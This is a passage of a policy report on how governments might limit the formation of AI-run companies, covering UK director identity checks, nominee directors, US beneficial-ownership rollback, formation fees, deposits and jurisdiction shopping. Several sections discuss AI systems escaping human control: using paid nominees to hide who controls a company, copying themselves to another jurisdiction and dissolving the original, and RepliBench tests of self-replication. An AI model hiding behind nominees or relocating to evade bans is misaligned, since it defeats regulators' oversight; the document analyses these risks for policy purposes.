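The United Kingdom has moved the identity check to the registry. The register used to accept entries without checking them, and Findley and colleagues found a Mr XXXXXX and a Mr Jesus Christ, resident in "Heaven". Since 18 November 2025, nobody can form a UK company until its directors have verified their identities. People with significant control have 14 days after incorporation to do the same. Both groups can use a free government service or an authorised agent. Existing directors and controllers had to comply in stages over the following year.

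Compliance was slow and then rose quickly:

- In May 2026, halfway through the year, about a third of the six to seven million people affected had finished, according to Southworth (2026), in *Six months into Companies House identity verification process*.
- By the end of June, 55% of directors and 42% of people with significant control had done so, according to Geary (2026), in *Millions of directors still unverified*.
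- By 11 November, 88.1% of companies had met the requirements and another 11.4% were on a path to compliance or enforcement, according to Salvador (2026), in *Companies House starts targeted enforcement as identity checks reach 12 million appointments*.

The checks also corrected errors in the register. Companies House's *Identity verification is making the UK's company register more trustworthy* (2026) reports more than 75,000 corrections to personal details and 14,000 inaccurate addresses for people with significant control. Some of the errors were presumably trivial, since Southworth, a solicitor, lists mismatched names and birth dates among the reasons for rejected filings. Compliance figures count the people who passed, so they don't show how many fraudsters gave up or paid a real person to sign instead.

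Penalties have been mild so far. The first prosecutions by the Insolvency Service, which investigates company misconduct, ended in September 2026 with fines of £80, £166 and £307 for three directors. With costs and surcharges, they paid between £197 and £515 each, according to the Insolvency Service's *Directors warned to verify identities with Companies House* (2026). Two had acted as directors while unverified. The third had verified his own identity but let a colleague continue unverified. The cases also covered late company filings. None involved a fake person or a nominee, so they are weak evidence of how courts would punish either.

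The identity checks still have gaps. The government's announced timetable left companies that serve as directors, and the officers of companies that own other companies, until later in 2026 or 2027, according to DLA Piper (2025). In the phone-case example, this would delay the checks on the people who act for B as A's owner. People who only file papers don't have to verify their identity before the end of 2027, according to PKF Francis Clark (2026). These gaps matter less because every UK company needs at least one human director, who must now pass the check.

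The audit results make the use of authorised agents more worrying. Agents that verify a client are legally responsible for doing so correctly, and those that fall short can lose the right to file or face prosecution, according to ACCA's *Companies House identity verification*. These penalties give them a stronger incentive to check clients properly than most agents had during the experiments. Whether the penalties work will depend on how often the registry inspects agents, and a new round of test emails to authorised agents would be a cheap way to find out.

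Forged documents are a threat to any remote identity check. In early 2024, a reporter for the technology site 404 Media passed a cryptocurrency exchange's identity check with a picture of a fake document bought online. Later that year, the US Treasury's financial crimes bureau, FinCEN, warned banks that reports of AI-generated or altered identity documents had been rising since 2023. Photographs of documents are the easiest evidence to fake. Checks that read a passport's chip and compare the holder's face with the photo stored on it are harder to defeat, and in-person checks are harder still.

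There is little evidence on what AI agents can do alone, and it is old. In April 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute published RepliBench, a set of tests of whether AI agents could copy themselves and obtain resources without help. Models at the time could rent computers but struggled with the identity checks. AI agents have improved so much since then that this result is weak evidence about current ones.

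A founder doesn't need to forge anything, however, if a real person will sign for a small fee. Verification cannot prevent this, but it links all of a person's companies to one identity, so they can be counted. Previously, the same person could appear on the register under several spellings and birth dates. The UK doesn't cap the number of companies per person, and someone who has verified once can reuse that identity for each new company. But a government that wanted a cap would need a system of this kind.

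### Real people who control nothing

In December 2009, Thai forces seized a cargo plane in Bangkok carrying 35 tons of North Korean weapons bound for Iran. Investigators traced it to SP Trading, a New Zealand company whose only director was Lu Zhang, a 28-year-old who had cooked at a Burger King in Auckland. According to Findley and colleagues, a formation agent called the GT Group paid Lu $15 for each document she signed. She was the director of scores of companies and apparently had no idea what SP Trading did. A court convicted her of 74 counts of giving a false address and soon released her. When their book came out in 2014, nobody had identified the people behind the shipment.

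Lu would probably have passed a modern identity check, because she was a real person who lived in the country and only her address was false. Investigators quickly found the right name through the register, but it didn't help them.

Some agents advertise this ignorance. One firm in Panama promised that its nominee directors would be "completely ignorant to the happenings of your corporation", according to ICIJ, a consortium of investigative journalists. *Signatures for Sale*, a World Bank report by Nielson and Sharman, draws on thousands of test enquiries to agents to examine how criminals use such arrangements to hide who controls a shell company. An AI system could use them just as easily, since a nominee who never meets the client has no reason to care whether the client is human.

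Officials can look for nominees in two ways. The simpler is to compare the register with other records. Tax Justice Network's *Beneficial ownership verification* (2019) recommends automatically checking declared owners against government databases, for example to see whether a tax number matches the name. Such checks would catch invented people, and Moody's has found thousands of directors in its database who were supposedly newborn or older than anyone on record. They would miss the student who signed for D. A comparison with tax returns might catch the student, because officials would have reason to question someone who earns $12,000 a year and supposedly owns a business with profits of $3 million. That comparison works only for companies that make and report profits, so it would not help with a new shell company.

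The number of posts a person holds is another clue. If officials reviewed everyone with more than 20 companies, a founder who wanted 1,000 would need at least 50 nominees to avoid review. The founder could afford this at $15 a signature, but recruiting 50 people takes time, and any of them might reveal the arrangement.

Testing control directly is expensive. An inspector could ask the named owner what the company sells, who can move its money, and how to stop the software that runs it. Someone who has only lent a name would struggle with the last question, though the AI system could supply the answers if the interview took place by email. Inspectors could not do this for every company, but testing one in a hundred and seriously punishing false declarations might make it risky to sign one. At present the risk looks small in many places, as Lu's case suggests.

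A person who owns an AI-run company but never reads its output would pass this test if they knew how to switch the system off. The register would correctly list them as the owner, but the entry would not show whether they supervise the AI.

### Who looks at the entry later

Tests like these require someone to have the data and a reason to look at it. The US federal government briefly collected the data and is now deleting most of it.

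The Corporate Transparency Act became law in January 2021. From January 2024, it required companies to give FinCEN the names, birth dates, addresses and identity documents of anyone who owned at least 25% of the company or had substantial control over it. FinCEN assumed that every company would have at least one such person, so it made no provision for Bayern's ring. Companies formed from 2024 onwards also had to name whoever had filed their papers or directed the filing. This may have been the most useful requirement for limiting numbers, since it would have shown when one person was behind thousands of new companies.

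The US beneficial ownership reporting rules covered about 32 million companies, according to Bisanz, Resnikoff and colleagues (2026), in *FinCEN Permanently Eliminates BOI Reporting Requirements for US Companies and US Persons*. District courts in Texas suspended the rules in late 2024 and early 2025. They came back into force on 18 February 2025, but less than two weeks later the Treasury announced that it would not enforce them against US citizens or domestic companies. An interim rule in March exempted every company formed in the United States. The rules then covered only about 20,000 foreign companies, fewer than one in a thousand of the original total.

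The final rule of August 2026 made domestic companies' exemption from reporting their owners permanent. U.S. Treasury's *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* (2026) describes the old rule as a burden on millions of law-abiding business owners and says the change does not compromise national security. FinCEN will also delete, all at once, what domestic companies and US persons have already reported. A foreign company that registers to do business in a US state still has to report its foreign owners. But a Wyoming LLC formed by a foreigner does not, because it is a domestic company whoever owns it. The remaining requirement therefore doesn't cover the kind of company that an anonymous founder abroad would be most likely to choose.

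*Domestic entities off the hook for beneficial ownership reporting under final rule* (Leddy, 2026) reports that Scott Greytak of Transparency International's US branch called the result a "blueprint" for drug cartels and other criminals. The FATF was evaluating the United States at the time, and campaigners expect it to criticise the change. The Treasury replies that the act requires it to weigh the usefulness of the information against the burden on companies. The old system collected names from tens of millions of small businesses to find a few criminals, and a criminal could have named a nominee. But even a false name in a federal database gives an investigator someone to question, and knowingly submitting one was a crime.

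Banks still have to identify the owners of companies that open accounts, and the IRS holds the names of responsible parties. Neither record covers a company that has no bank account and no tax number, and tax confidentiality limits who can see the IRS records.

New York tried to fill the gap at the state level. Its LLC Transparency Act took effect in January 2026, but it borrows its definitions from the federal act, so the federal exemption carried over. Legislators passed a bill to include domestic LLCs, but Governor Kathy Hochul vetoed it in December 2025. The New York act therefore applies only to LLCs formed abroad that register to do business in the state.

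In November 2022, the EU's Court of Justice struck down a rule that had opened company ownership registers to the general public, because it interfered too much with owners' privacy. Luxembourg, the Netherlands and several other countries quickly closed public access. A 2024 directive gives access to people with a legitimate interest, such as journalists and campaigners who investigate financial crime, and member states had until July 2026 to write this into national law. Police and tax authorities never lost access, but they usually search for a company they already suspect. A researcher with the whole dataset can look for patterns, such as one nominee listed for 4,000 companies or two companies that own each other. A registry could run those searches itself without publishing anyone's name.

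The US decision may not be final. In December 2025 a federal appeals court upheld the Corporate Transparency Act against a constitutional challenge, and a petition to the Supreme Court was pending in August 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements for U.S. Companies* (2026). The act is still law, and if it survives, a later administration could restore domestic reporting with a new rule. It would have to collect the deleted names again, along with the names of those who own companies formed while there was no federal register.

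## Do fees and filing limits reduce the number of new companies?

Governments can slow the formation of companies even where they cannot tell who controls them. A fee for each new company deters founders who do not expect the company to be worth more than the fee. A cap on how many companies one person may form, in total or per day, also limits new companies, but only if officials can recognise the person. An annual fee reduces the number of companies in existence by shortening their lifetimes.

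### What companies pay now

Forming a company costs about the same in Wyoming, Delaware and the United Kingdom, but the cost of keeping one varies. The UK figures are Companies House fees in force since 1 February 2026.

| | Online formation | Annual charge | Annual charges over five years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wyoming LLC | $103.75 | $60 for most companies | $300 |
| Delaware LLC | $110 | $400 | $2,000 |
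| UK company | £100 | £50 | £250 |

VJM Global's *Delaware LLC Formation Costs in 2026* gives both Delaware figures.

An annual charge does little to deter founders who never meant to keep their company. Delaware collects its annual tax on 1 June of the following year, so a company that opens in January, takes customers' deposits and vanishes by March will never pay it. Many British owners abandon their companies. *UK company dissolutions reach 787,120 as Crown collects £129m* (Ingham, 2026) reports that the UK registrar struck off 174,269 companies between April and September 2026, typically because they had stopped filing their annual documents. These made up 47% of all dissolutions in the period.

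Whatever a dissolved company still owns passes to the Crown. This gives owners a good reason to keep a company registered if it has money in the bank, but not if it is empty. In the year to March 2026, Crown officials processed 100,668 cases in which a dissolved company had left less than £300. Removing a company from the register also takes time, and at the end of that March about 8% of the companies on the UK register were partway through dissolution. Of these charges, only the formation fee affects a company that will exist for a month.

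### Which companies a fee deters

A simple model shows which companies a fee keeps out. Suppose that most possible companies would earn little and a few would earn a lot. The exponential distribution is a standard way to describe such a spread, and it needs only one number, the mean expected profit m. The share of possible companies still worth founding after a fee f is then

share = exp(−f/m).

The figures in the table are an illustration, with means chosen to represent disposable companies and ordinary businesses.

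| Mean expected profit per company | Share worth founding with a $100 fee | Share worth founding with a $500 fee |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $200 | 61% | 8% |
| $20,000 | 99.5% | 98% |

Fees deter disposable companies but deter few valuable ones, so the economy loses little. If companies would earn $200 on average, a $100 fee keeps out companies that would have earned an average of about $46.

Fees may therefore deter software that forms companies by the thousand because each one costs almost nothing. But a fee mainly deters companies that expect little profit, whether or not they would do harm. A fraudster who expects to collect $50,000 in deposits will still pay $500. The Delaware Division of Corporations' *Division of Corporations Fee Schedule* (2026) lists one-hour processing of a partnership document for $1,000, which suggests that the basic fee matters little to some filers.

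The formula also gives only the share of possible companies that would remain, and AI could greatly increase the number of possible companies. Suppose that human founders have ideas for a million companies, with a mean expected profit of $20,000, and that AI makes another 100 million possible, with a mean of $200. A $500 fee would leave about 975,000 human-run companies and 8.2 million AI-run ones. A $1,000 fee would leave about 951,000 human-run companies and 674,000 AI-run ones.

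So a fee can prevent even a very large number of companies from forming if it is several times what a typical disposable company earns. But earnings may not stay low. If AI-run companies became ten times as profitable, the same $1,000 fee would leave 61 million of them.

### One tax number per person per day

The IRS issues only one employer identification number (EIN) per responsible party per day. In April 2011, during a surge in requests, it limited each responsible party to five per business day, according to TheTaxBook's *EIN Requests* (2011). On 21 May 2012 it cut the limit to one a day to treat taxpayers fairly, not to control the number of companies.

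The limit does little to restrict a large group. A thousand cooperating people could obtain 365,000 numbers a year. That is more than the 334,461 entities formed in Delaware in 2025 (Delaware Division of Corporations, *Annual Report Statistics*) and 45% of the 815,277 companies formed in the United Kingdom in the year to March 2026.

Americans filed 5.6 million business applications in 2025, according to PYMNTS's *Business Applications Jump 24% as AI Lowers Startup Costs* (2026). These are mostly requests for EINs, so they are fair to compare with the 365,000, although many come from businesses that are not companies. Without breaking the rule, a thousand people could add those 365,000 applications, or 6.5%, to the national total, and about 15,000 people could double it.

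Most of the businesses behind these applications stay tiny or never open. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Business Formation Statistics* (2026) counted 534,947 applications in September 2026 and projected that they would produce 29,022 businesses with a payroll within a year. A surge of companies with no employees would therefore be hard to spot in the application figures alone.

For a group this large, fees are a bigger obstacle than the daily limit. Forming 365,000 Wyoming LLCs would cost $37.9 million, and renewing them would cost another $21.9 million a year. The daily limit adds only the cost of paying members for the use of their names. If each member charged $10,000 a year, that would add about $27 per company.

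The daily limit is too loose to raise the price of a signature much. Under a lifetime cap of five companies per person, the same $10,000 would come to $2,000 per company.

### What happened when the UK raised its fee

The United Kingdom raised its online company formation fee from £12 to £50 in May 2024, according to SME Web's *Companies House to double incorporation fee from £50 to £100*, and to £100 in February 2026. New incorporations fell after both rises, but other things had also changed each time.

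| Period | New companies | Change on a year earlier | What else was going on |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| April 2024 to March 2025 | 801,864 | −10.0% | New economic crime law from March 2024 |
| July to September 2025 | 215,982 | +12.7% | Fee the same in both years |
| January to March 2026 | 204,612 | −3.1% | Identity checks from November 2025 |
| April to June 2026 | 192,287 | About −8% | Identity checks, a new counting method and a June outage |

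The 10% fall in the first row comes from Companies House's *Companies register activities April 2024 to March 2025* (2025). Companies House published the new fees ten weeks before they took effect, so some founders probably filed early, which would make the later fall look larger. The economic crime law also made cheap companies less convenient, for instance by banning PO boxes as registered addresses.

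Incorporations then recovered, although the fee was not cut. Companies House's *Incorporated companies in the UK July to September 2025* shows 12.7% more incorporations than in the same months of 2024, when the fee was also £50. Other factors can evidently change the total by as much as the fee appeared to.

The size of the register also depended on closures. In the year to March 2025, incorporations fell by about 89,000, dissolutions rose by about 64,000, and the register's growth slowed from 4.6% to 1.4%. The fee for the annual confirmation statement had risen from £13 to £34 in May 2024, which may have persuaded some owners to close idle companies. In 2026 the government raised it again, to £50, and cut the fee for closing a company voluntarily from £33 to £13. Like the rise, the cut should help reduce the number of idle companies, because a high closing fee encourages owners to leave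 them on the register.

The effect of the 2026 fee rise is hard to separate from that of identity verification, which became compulsory for new directors eleven weeks earlier. A report described in SME Web's *New incorporations down in 2025 but number of active companies at eight-year high* attributed an unusually sharp drop in incorporations at the end of 2025 to the checks. Monthly figures help a little, because the fee changed on a known day when the checks were already in force. Your Company Formations' *YCF Business Formation Barometer*, a formation agent's analysis of the register, found that formations in January, just before the fee rise, were 3.4% higher than a year earlier, while those in February were 10.3% lower.

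Much of that swing was due to timing. Incorporations were 3.4% lower than a year earlier in January and February combined, and 3.2% lower in March. The agent concluded that founders had absorbed the higher fee within the quarter, but later official figures make this doubtful. Incorporations fell from 209,798 in Companies House's *Incorporated companies in the UK April to June 2025* (2025) to 192,287 in its *Incorporated companies in the UK* (2026). The comparison is approximate, because the later release counts companies differently and some online services were down for several days in June.

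The CRO, the Irish companies registry, recorded 11.3% more incorporations in the second quarter of 2026 than a year before, which is evidence against a general slump in new businesses across the region. British founders moving to Ireland could explain only a small part of the British fall, since the Irish increase was 774 companies and the British fall was about 17,500. The cause was probably specific to the UK, either the fee, the identity checks, or both.

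The best sign that the fee itself mattered comes from dormant companies, which founders register to secure a name or a structure before they have any business to run. Founders registered 1,579 of these in January 2026, against 591 a year earlier, but only 704 in February and March together, half as many as in those months the year before. This is roughly what the exponential model predicts, because founders with no immediate business have the least reason to pay. But dormant companies made up only about 1% of all formations. In the same quarter, registrations of business software companies rose by 86%, from 4,035 to 7,506, which the agent attributes to demand for AI. The £100 fee did not visibly stop growth in the part of the economy where AI had made new companies most attractive.

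### Better estimates from Portugal and Mexico

In 2005, Portugal began opening offices where founders could register a company in about an hour, and the cost fell from around €2,000 to under €400. The offices opened in some towns before others, which makes the effect of the reform easier to isolate because economists can compare towns that had an office with towns still waiting for one. *Do Entry Regulations Deter Entrepreneurship and Job Creation?* (Branstetter et al., 2014) estimates that the reform raised the number of start-ups by about 17%.

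The additional Portuguese firms were mostly small, and their founders had relatively little education. Many were in farming, construction or retail, and they were less likely than other new firms to survive for two years. The high cost had been keeping out the weakest firms, as expected under the exponential model.

Starting in 2002, Mexico cut the time to register a business in some municipalities from about a month to a day or two. *License to Sell* (Bruhn, 2011) finds that this increased the number of registered businesses by 5% in eligible industries. Most of the new owners had been employees. Existing informal businesses did not register in large numbers.

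The same formula gives very different results for Britain and Portugal. If the £38 fee increase alone caused the 10% fall in British incorporations, the mean expected profit was about £360 per company. In Portugal, a saving of about €1,600 produced a 17% increase, which implies a mean of about €10,000. Either the other changes in British law caused much of the fall, or the earlier £12 fee had allowed many nearly worthless companies to form that even the reformed Portuguese fee would have deterred.

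To illustrate the second explanation, suppose that one in five possible British companies had a mean expected profit of £50, and the rest had a mean of £20,000. Raising the fee from £12 to £50 would then reduce foundings by 9%, and raising it again to £100 would reduce them by another 6%. Almost all the missing companies would come from the low-profit fifth. No one knows whether the real mixture looks like this, but if it does, fees of this size reduce the number of disposable companies by a larger percentage than they reduce the total.

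### When every corporation needed an act of the legislature

The United States once limited the number of corporations much more tightly. In the early republic, a group that wanted to incorporate had to persuade a state legislature to pass a special act granting its charter. The economist Joseph Davis, writing in 1917, counted 335 business charters granted up to 1800, nearly all of them in the previous two decades.

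Legislatures then granted far more charters. Sylla and Wright (2013), in *Corporation Formation in the Antebellum United States in Comparative Context*, count 22,419 special charters for businesses between 1790 and 1860. That averages more than 300 a year, which was more than legislators could examine carefully. Delaware alone now forms more than 300 entities in less than half a day.

General incorporation laws gradually replaced special charters. New York passed one for manufacturers in 1811, but most states acted between the 1830s and the 1870s, and many then banned special charters. Under a general law, anyone who filed the right papers and paid the fee could form a corporation. When the federal government began to tax corporate income in 1909, more than 260,000 corporations filed returns.

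The figures before and after are hard to compare because the 1909 figure counts existing companies, while the earlier ones count new companies. The population also roughly tripled in the meantime and the country industrialised, so some of the increase would have happened under any system. But a legislature that sat for a few months a year could hardly have passed tens of thousands of charter bills, so requiring it to approve each company would eventually have limited the number, whatever founders were willing to pay.

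Approving each charter individually also caused problems that a fee does not. Founders with political friends got charters more easily, some paid bribes, and established firms lobbied against charters for competitors. Public anger at this favouritism was one of the main reasons states adopted general incorporation laws. The approval committee in Delaware's draft AI law would bring back a version of individual approval for a small class of companies. If the committee had to approve every AI-run company, it would face the same pressures.

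### How far evidence about human founders applies to AI

Evidence from human founders shows that cheaper registration leads to more companies, and that the additional ones tend to be marginal. The same evidence is a much weaker guide to how large the effect would be for companies that AI systems run.

The trouble of registering is part of what deters people, and Mexico's reform worked mainly by saving them time. An AI agent can fill in a thousand forms without tiring or missing a day's work, so complicated paperwork would slow human founders but barely affect AI-run companies, which is the opposite of what a government worried about AI would want. A fee doesn't have this weakness, because an AI agent has to pay the same $100 as anyone else.

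People rarely form more than a few companies, and a $500 fee is a small part of the cost of opening a café, for example. For someone who wants a thousand companies, the fees would total $500,000, and a program that compares each company's cost with its expected return would drop the unprofitable ones. A fee might therefore reduce the number of AI-run companies more than the number of human-run ones, at least while most AI-run companies earn little.

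AI also changes the number of businesses worth attempting. PYMNTS reports research by the trading firm Citadel Securities showing that US business applications have risen 24% since ChatGPT launched in late 2022, with the strongest growth in the sectors most exposed to AI. The one-a-day EIN limit was in force throughout. The pattern is consistent with AI making more small businesses viable, though it doesn't prove that AI caused the increase. An estimate from Portugal in 2005 can't be used to predict how many more businesses there will be.

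### Sparing people who want one company

A fee high enough to stop mass formation would be paid mostly by people who are not forming companies in bulk. If the United Kingdom raised its fee from £100 to £500 and the number of incorporations stayed at its present level, founders would pay an extra £326 million a year. The exponential model leaves out some of the harm because it assumes that anyone with a profitable idea can find the money. Someone who expects to earn £5,000 from a cleaning business may not have £500 to spare. The Portuguese results suggest that the people excluded by a high fee would often be less educated.

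A graduated fee would charge more for each additional company that the same person forms. If the first cost $100, the second $200, and so on, a founder with one company would pay no more than in Wyoming today. Ten companies would cost $5,500, and a thousand would cost just over $50 million, compared with $100,000 at a flat $100 each. A landlord with forty LLCs would pay $82,000, so legislators might prefer smaller increases or a discount for companies that own property.

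Nominees would greatly weaken a graduated fee. A founder who spread a thousand companies evenly among a hundred nominees would pay $550,000 in fees, about a hundredth of the total for registering them all under one name. With a thousand nominees, the fees would fall to $100,000, plus whatever the nominees charged.

A refundable deposit relies less on knowing who is behind each company. Suppose founders had to deposit $1,000 with the state for each company, and got it back after paying the company's debts and closing it properly. At an interest rate of 5%, this would cost an honest owner $50 a year in lost interest. Anyone running 365,000 companies would have to tie up $365 million, however many nominees they used. People with little money would struggle to find $1,000, so the state could waive the deposit for a person's first company. But waivers would make nominees more valuable, because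 each nominee could sign for one company without a deposit.

The rules for returning the deposit would matter as much as its amount. If the state repaid it on the day a company closed, whoever ran a month-long fraud would lose about $4 in interest. Officials would have to keep the deposit long enough for victims to notice the loss and complain, and an honest founder who needed the money for another business would have to wait as long.

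## Can founders escape the rules by incorporating elsewhere?

A deposit, a fee or a cap applies only to companies formed under the law that imposes it. If Wyoming demanded $1,000 for every new LLC, a founder in Ohio could file the papers in another state and serve the same customers. LoPucki and Bayern both think that the option to incorporate elsewhere defeats any attempt by one government to keep software from controlling companies. Evidence from Europe and Scotland suggests that founders incorporate elsewhere when the savings are large, but that most incorporate at home. Governments where the companies do business can also take away much of the benefit.

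### Changing a company's law without moving the company

Under the internal affairs doctrine, the law of the place where a company was formed governs its internal affairs wherever it operates. LoPucki points out that this law covers dealings between owners and managers, and also who may form a company, what the founder must disclose and whether any human has to take part in running it. Only courts in the place of formation can dissolve the company. An Ohio court could order a Wyoming LLC to pay damages and could seize its assets in Ohio, but it could not dissolve the LLC.

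A company that already exists can change its governing law in four ways:

- **Sale of assets.** The company forms a second company in the new jurisdiction, transfers everything to it and dissolves. This works between almost any two places and may leave no public record.
- **Merger.** The company merges into a new one formed in the destination, if the law of both places allows it.
- **Conversion.** The company files a form and becomes a company of the new jurisdiction. In Delaware, it remains the same legal entity and does not have to wind up its business.
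- **Domestication.** Delaware and Nevada let a company from outside the United States become a local company while it continues to exist under its original law. If the first country turns hostile, the company can give up that registration and keep the American one.

LoPucki found that, as of 2018, six of the eight foreign jurisdictions from the earlier survey let companies both enter and leave by at least one of these routes. China and Japan allowed none, so a company there could leave only by selling its assets and sending the money abroad.

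Moving to another jurisdiction is easiest for a company with little history. Selling assets to a new company elsewhere can trigger taxes, and some contracts and licences cannot pass to a new owner without consent. A founder who picks the jurisdiction at the start avoids both problems, so a limit on new companies is easier to escape than a rule imposed on established ones.

LoPucki adds that software can copy itself to the new jurisdiction and dissolve the original company, whereas a human controller would have to move there to escape the old one. This is an advantage for a company that no human controls. It matters much less for an AI-run company whose owner lives in Ohio, because Ohio's courts and police can reach the owner wherever the company is registered.

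### The chance that one jurisdiction stays open

LoPucki's company with copies in ten jurisdictions, each 90% likely to ban it, can expect to survive in one, but only on average. If the decisions are independent, the chance that at least one jurisdiction stays open is

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%.

There is a 35% chance that none stays open, a 39% chance that exactly one does, and a 26% chance that two or more do. To have a 95% chance of surviving, the company would need copies in 29 such jurisdictions.

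LoPucki estimates that hundreds of governments actively compete to sell company registrations. If 200 jurisdictions decided independently, and each had a 99% chance of banning AI-controlled companies, there would still be an 87% chance that at least one allowed them.

Governments do not decide independently, however. The table keeps the ten jurisdictions and changes only how they reach their decisions.

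| How the ten jurisdictions decide | Average number left open | Chance that at least one stays open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Each decides independently | 1 | 65% |
| All ten adopt or reject one treaty | 1 | 10% |
| Nine share a treaty and one decides alone | 1 | 19% |
| Nine decide independently; if all nine ban, the tenth is only 50% likely to follow | 1.2 | 81% |

A treaty leaves the average unchanged but makes complete closure much more likely, because the jurisdictions either all close or all stay open. The last row represents charter competition, the rivalry among governments to attract incorporations and the fees they bring. Once nine jurisdictions have closed, the tenth can collect fees from every founder the others turned away, so it has more reason to stay open.

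Congress could set one rule for all fifty states. No comparable body exists for the whole world, so at least one jurisdiction would probably still allow AI systems to form and control companies. One such jurisdiction is enough for Bayern's argument, but whether it would undermine a limit on the number of these companies depends on how many founders used it.

### European founders and the British company

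Until 1999, many European countries applied the "real seat" doctrine, which required a business to incorporate where it had its headquarters. If a business run from Germany incorporated in Britain, a German court could treat it as a partnership and hold its owners liable for its debts. Then, in the *Centros* case, the European Court of Justice ruled that Denmark could not refuse to register a branch of a British company that did no business in Britain, even though the arrangement avoided Denmark's minimum capital rules. Further rulings in 2002 and 2003 removed most of the remaining doubt about whether a business could incorporate in one EU country and operate in another.

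Becht, Mayer and Wagner (2007), in *Where Do Firms Incorporate?*, measured the effect using records of more than two million companies formed in the United Kingdom between 1997 and 2006. They treated a company as foreign if most of its directors, or in a stricter version all of them, lived in one other country. They compared 1997–1999 with 2003–2006, and EU countries with non-EU countries, where the rulings did not apply.

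The average number of British companies formed each year by founders from each EU country rose from 146 to 671. Founders in Germany formed 600 in 1997 and more than 16,000 in 2006. Countries outside the EU had no similar surge. One of the new companies, Munich Stylist Limited, was a hairdresser's in Munich. Its single director was in Bavaria, and its registered office was in Huddersfield, at an address that German formation agents used.

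An Austrian founder needed €35,000 of capital and about €3,500 in set-up costs to form a company at home, whereas forming a British company cost about €425 and required almost no capital. The number of founders incorporating in Britain grew more from countries with high capital requirements or set-up costs, but the waiting time and number of procedures at home made no measurable difference. Formation agents made the move easy by handling the foreign paperwork, and those based in Germany registered 16,748 British companies in 2006.

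Many European governments later cut their own capital requirements. *Minimum Capital and Cross-Border Firm Formation in Europe* (Gelter, 2024) covers 31 countries from 1995 to 2020. For six of these countries, the table shows the average number of British companies formed each year by founders from that country, and the first year in which Gelter classes its minimum capital requirement as zero or trivial.

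| Founders' country | Low minimum from | 1996–2000 | 2001–2005 | 2006–2010 | 2011–2015 | 2016–2020 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| France | 2004 | 319 | 492 | 673 | 1,064 | 1,613 |
| Germany | 2009 | 201 | 4,564 | 6,587 | 1,782 | 1,485 |
| Poland | 2009 | 10 | 204 | 540 | 1,400 | 2,236 |
| Belgium | 2010 | 42 | 131 | 472 | 313 | 315 |
| Norway | 2012 | 8 | 556 | 3,966 | 2,026 | 902 |
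| Netherlands | 2013 | 326 | 802 | 1,535 | 898 | 614 |

The German figure fell by 73% after the reform, but the French and Polish figures kept rising after theirs. One reason is that Gelter identifies founders by citizenship, so a Polish builder with a genuine business in London counts as a Polish founder. In the statistical analysis, Gelter therefore adjusts for the number of migrants from each country living in the United Kingdom, and finds that when a country's minimum capital rose by 10% relative to income per head, its founders formed about 13% more British companies.

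Abolishing very high minimum capital requirements, roughly those above half a year's average income, reduced the flow of incorporations to Britain, but Gelter finds that abolishing smaller ones probably had no discernible effect. Becht and colleagues had concluded that even small differences in cost mattered a great deal, but they used a single capital figure for each country. Gelter's evidence is better on this point because it follows reforms as they happened.

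The reform explains only part of even the German fall. Austrian founders also began losing interest in British companies around 2007, years before Austria cut its own minimum. In an earlier study, Gelter concluded that the German reform had a modest effect on a decline that was already under way. He also found that British companies made up more than 5% of a country's new firms in only a few countries and years. Hornuf and Lindner (2016), in *The End of Regulatory Competition in European Company Law?*, name language barriers and the need to keep two sets of accounts as obstacles that European founders face and American ones do not.

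Most founders therefore stayed at home even when leaving would have saved them thousands of euros. That is reassuring for a government considering a modest fee, but less so if founders use AI, because an AI system can read foreign forms and keep two sets of accounts at little cost. The savings also grow with the number of companies, while a founder only has to learn the foreign system once. A founder with one company has little reason to go abroad to avoid a $1,000 deposit, but someone planning a thousand companies could avoid tying up $1 million.

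### What happened when Scottish partnerships had to name their owners

Founders can also escape a rule by choosing another type of entity in the same country. British companies had to start recording who controlled them in April 2016, but Scottish limited partnerships did not have to until 24 July 2017, according to Nicol (2017). These partnerships are legal persons that can own property, and some agents marketed them abroad for their secrecy. For over a year, a founder could avoid the rule by registering a partnership instead of a company.

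New registrations then fell sharply. The Herald, a Scottish newspaper, counted 131 in one week of July 2016 and seven in the same week a year later, when the rule began to take effect. There were 60 in August 2017, after which the numbers started to recover. The total for the first six months was 634, compared with about 3,400 at the July 2016 weekly rate. That is a drop of roughly four-fifths, though a single week is a rough baseline.

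The rule raised no fee and required no capital, so the fall suggests that many founders had chosen these partnerships for their secrecy. But not all the remaining founders were law firms and local businesses. The Herald put only 145 of the 634 partnerships in that group. Many partnerships also ignored the rule. An analysis by the anti-corruption group Global Witness found that 35% had failed to check who their ultimate owners were, according to Scottish Financial News' *Secrecy still shrouds many Scottish firms*.

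Some founders may have registered in England instead. FinanceFeeds' *Number of newly registered Scottish Limited Partnerships* reports that registrations of English limited partnerships rose as Scottish ones fell. English limited partnerships are not legal persons, and the new disclosure rule did not cover them. The timing is consistent with a switch, but it does not prove that the same people were behind both changes or show how much of the Scottish fall was a real reduction rather than a move to the English form.

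A cap on new LLCs alone would only weakly limit the number of AI-run companies, because a founder could form a corporation or limited partnership in the same state instead.

### Why governments stay open

Delaware has a clear incentive to keep registering AI-run companies, because company taxes and fees supply about a third of its revenue. A thousand AI-run LLCs would pay it $400,000 a year in tax, even if they did all their business elsewhere. Small countries can gain more relative to their size. The Marshall Islands, for instance, charges foreign groups to register DAOs as legal entities, and income from a few thousand registrations would matter more to it than to the United States.

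The British experience only partly supports LoPucki's prediction that the jurisdiction with the fewest restrictions will attract the most incorporations. Becht and colleagues found that founders chose Britain for its low cost and did not seem put off by its stronger enforcement of disclosure rules. The Scottish case suggests that some founders want secrecy, but a small-business owner, such as a hairdresser in Munich, mostly wants to incorporate cheaply.

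EU law prohibits annual taxes of the kind Delaware charges, so European governments had no comparable income to protect, but they competed anyway. Becht and colleagues suggest that governments disliked losing control over local businesses and were embarrassed when their own small firms registered abroad. Dutch officials said openly that their private company form had to compete with foreign ones. In Gelter's classification, the number of countries with little or no minimum capital rose from 4 of 31 in 1995 to 22 in 2020, while the number with a high minimum fell from 7 to 1.

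Governments lowered minimum capital requirements partly to compete with Britain, but also to encourage start-ups and to improve their place in a World Bank ranking that penalised such requirements. Some countries have since tightened their rules. Hungary returned to a high minimum in 2014, and Denmark abandoned its very low one in 2019. Other governments could do the same, but one that acts alone is likely to face complaints that it is driving new businesses abroad.

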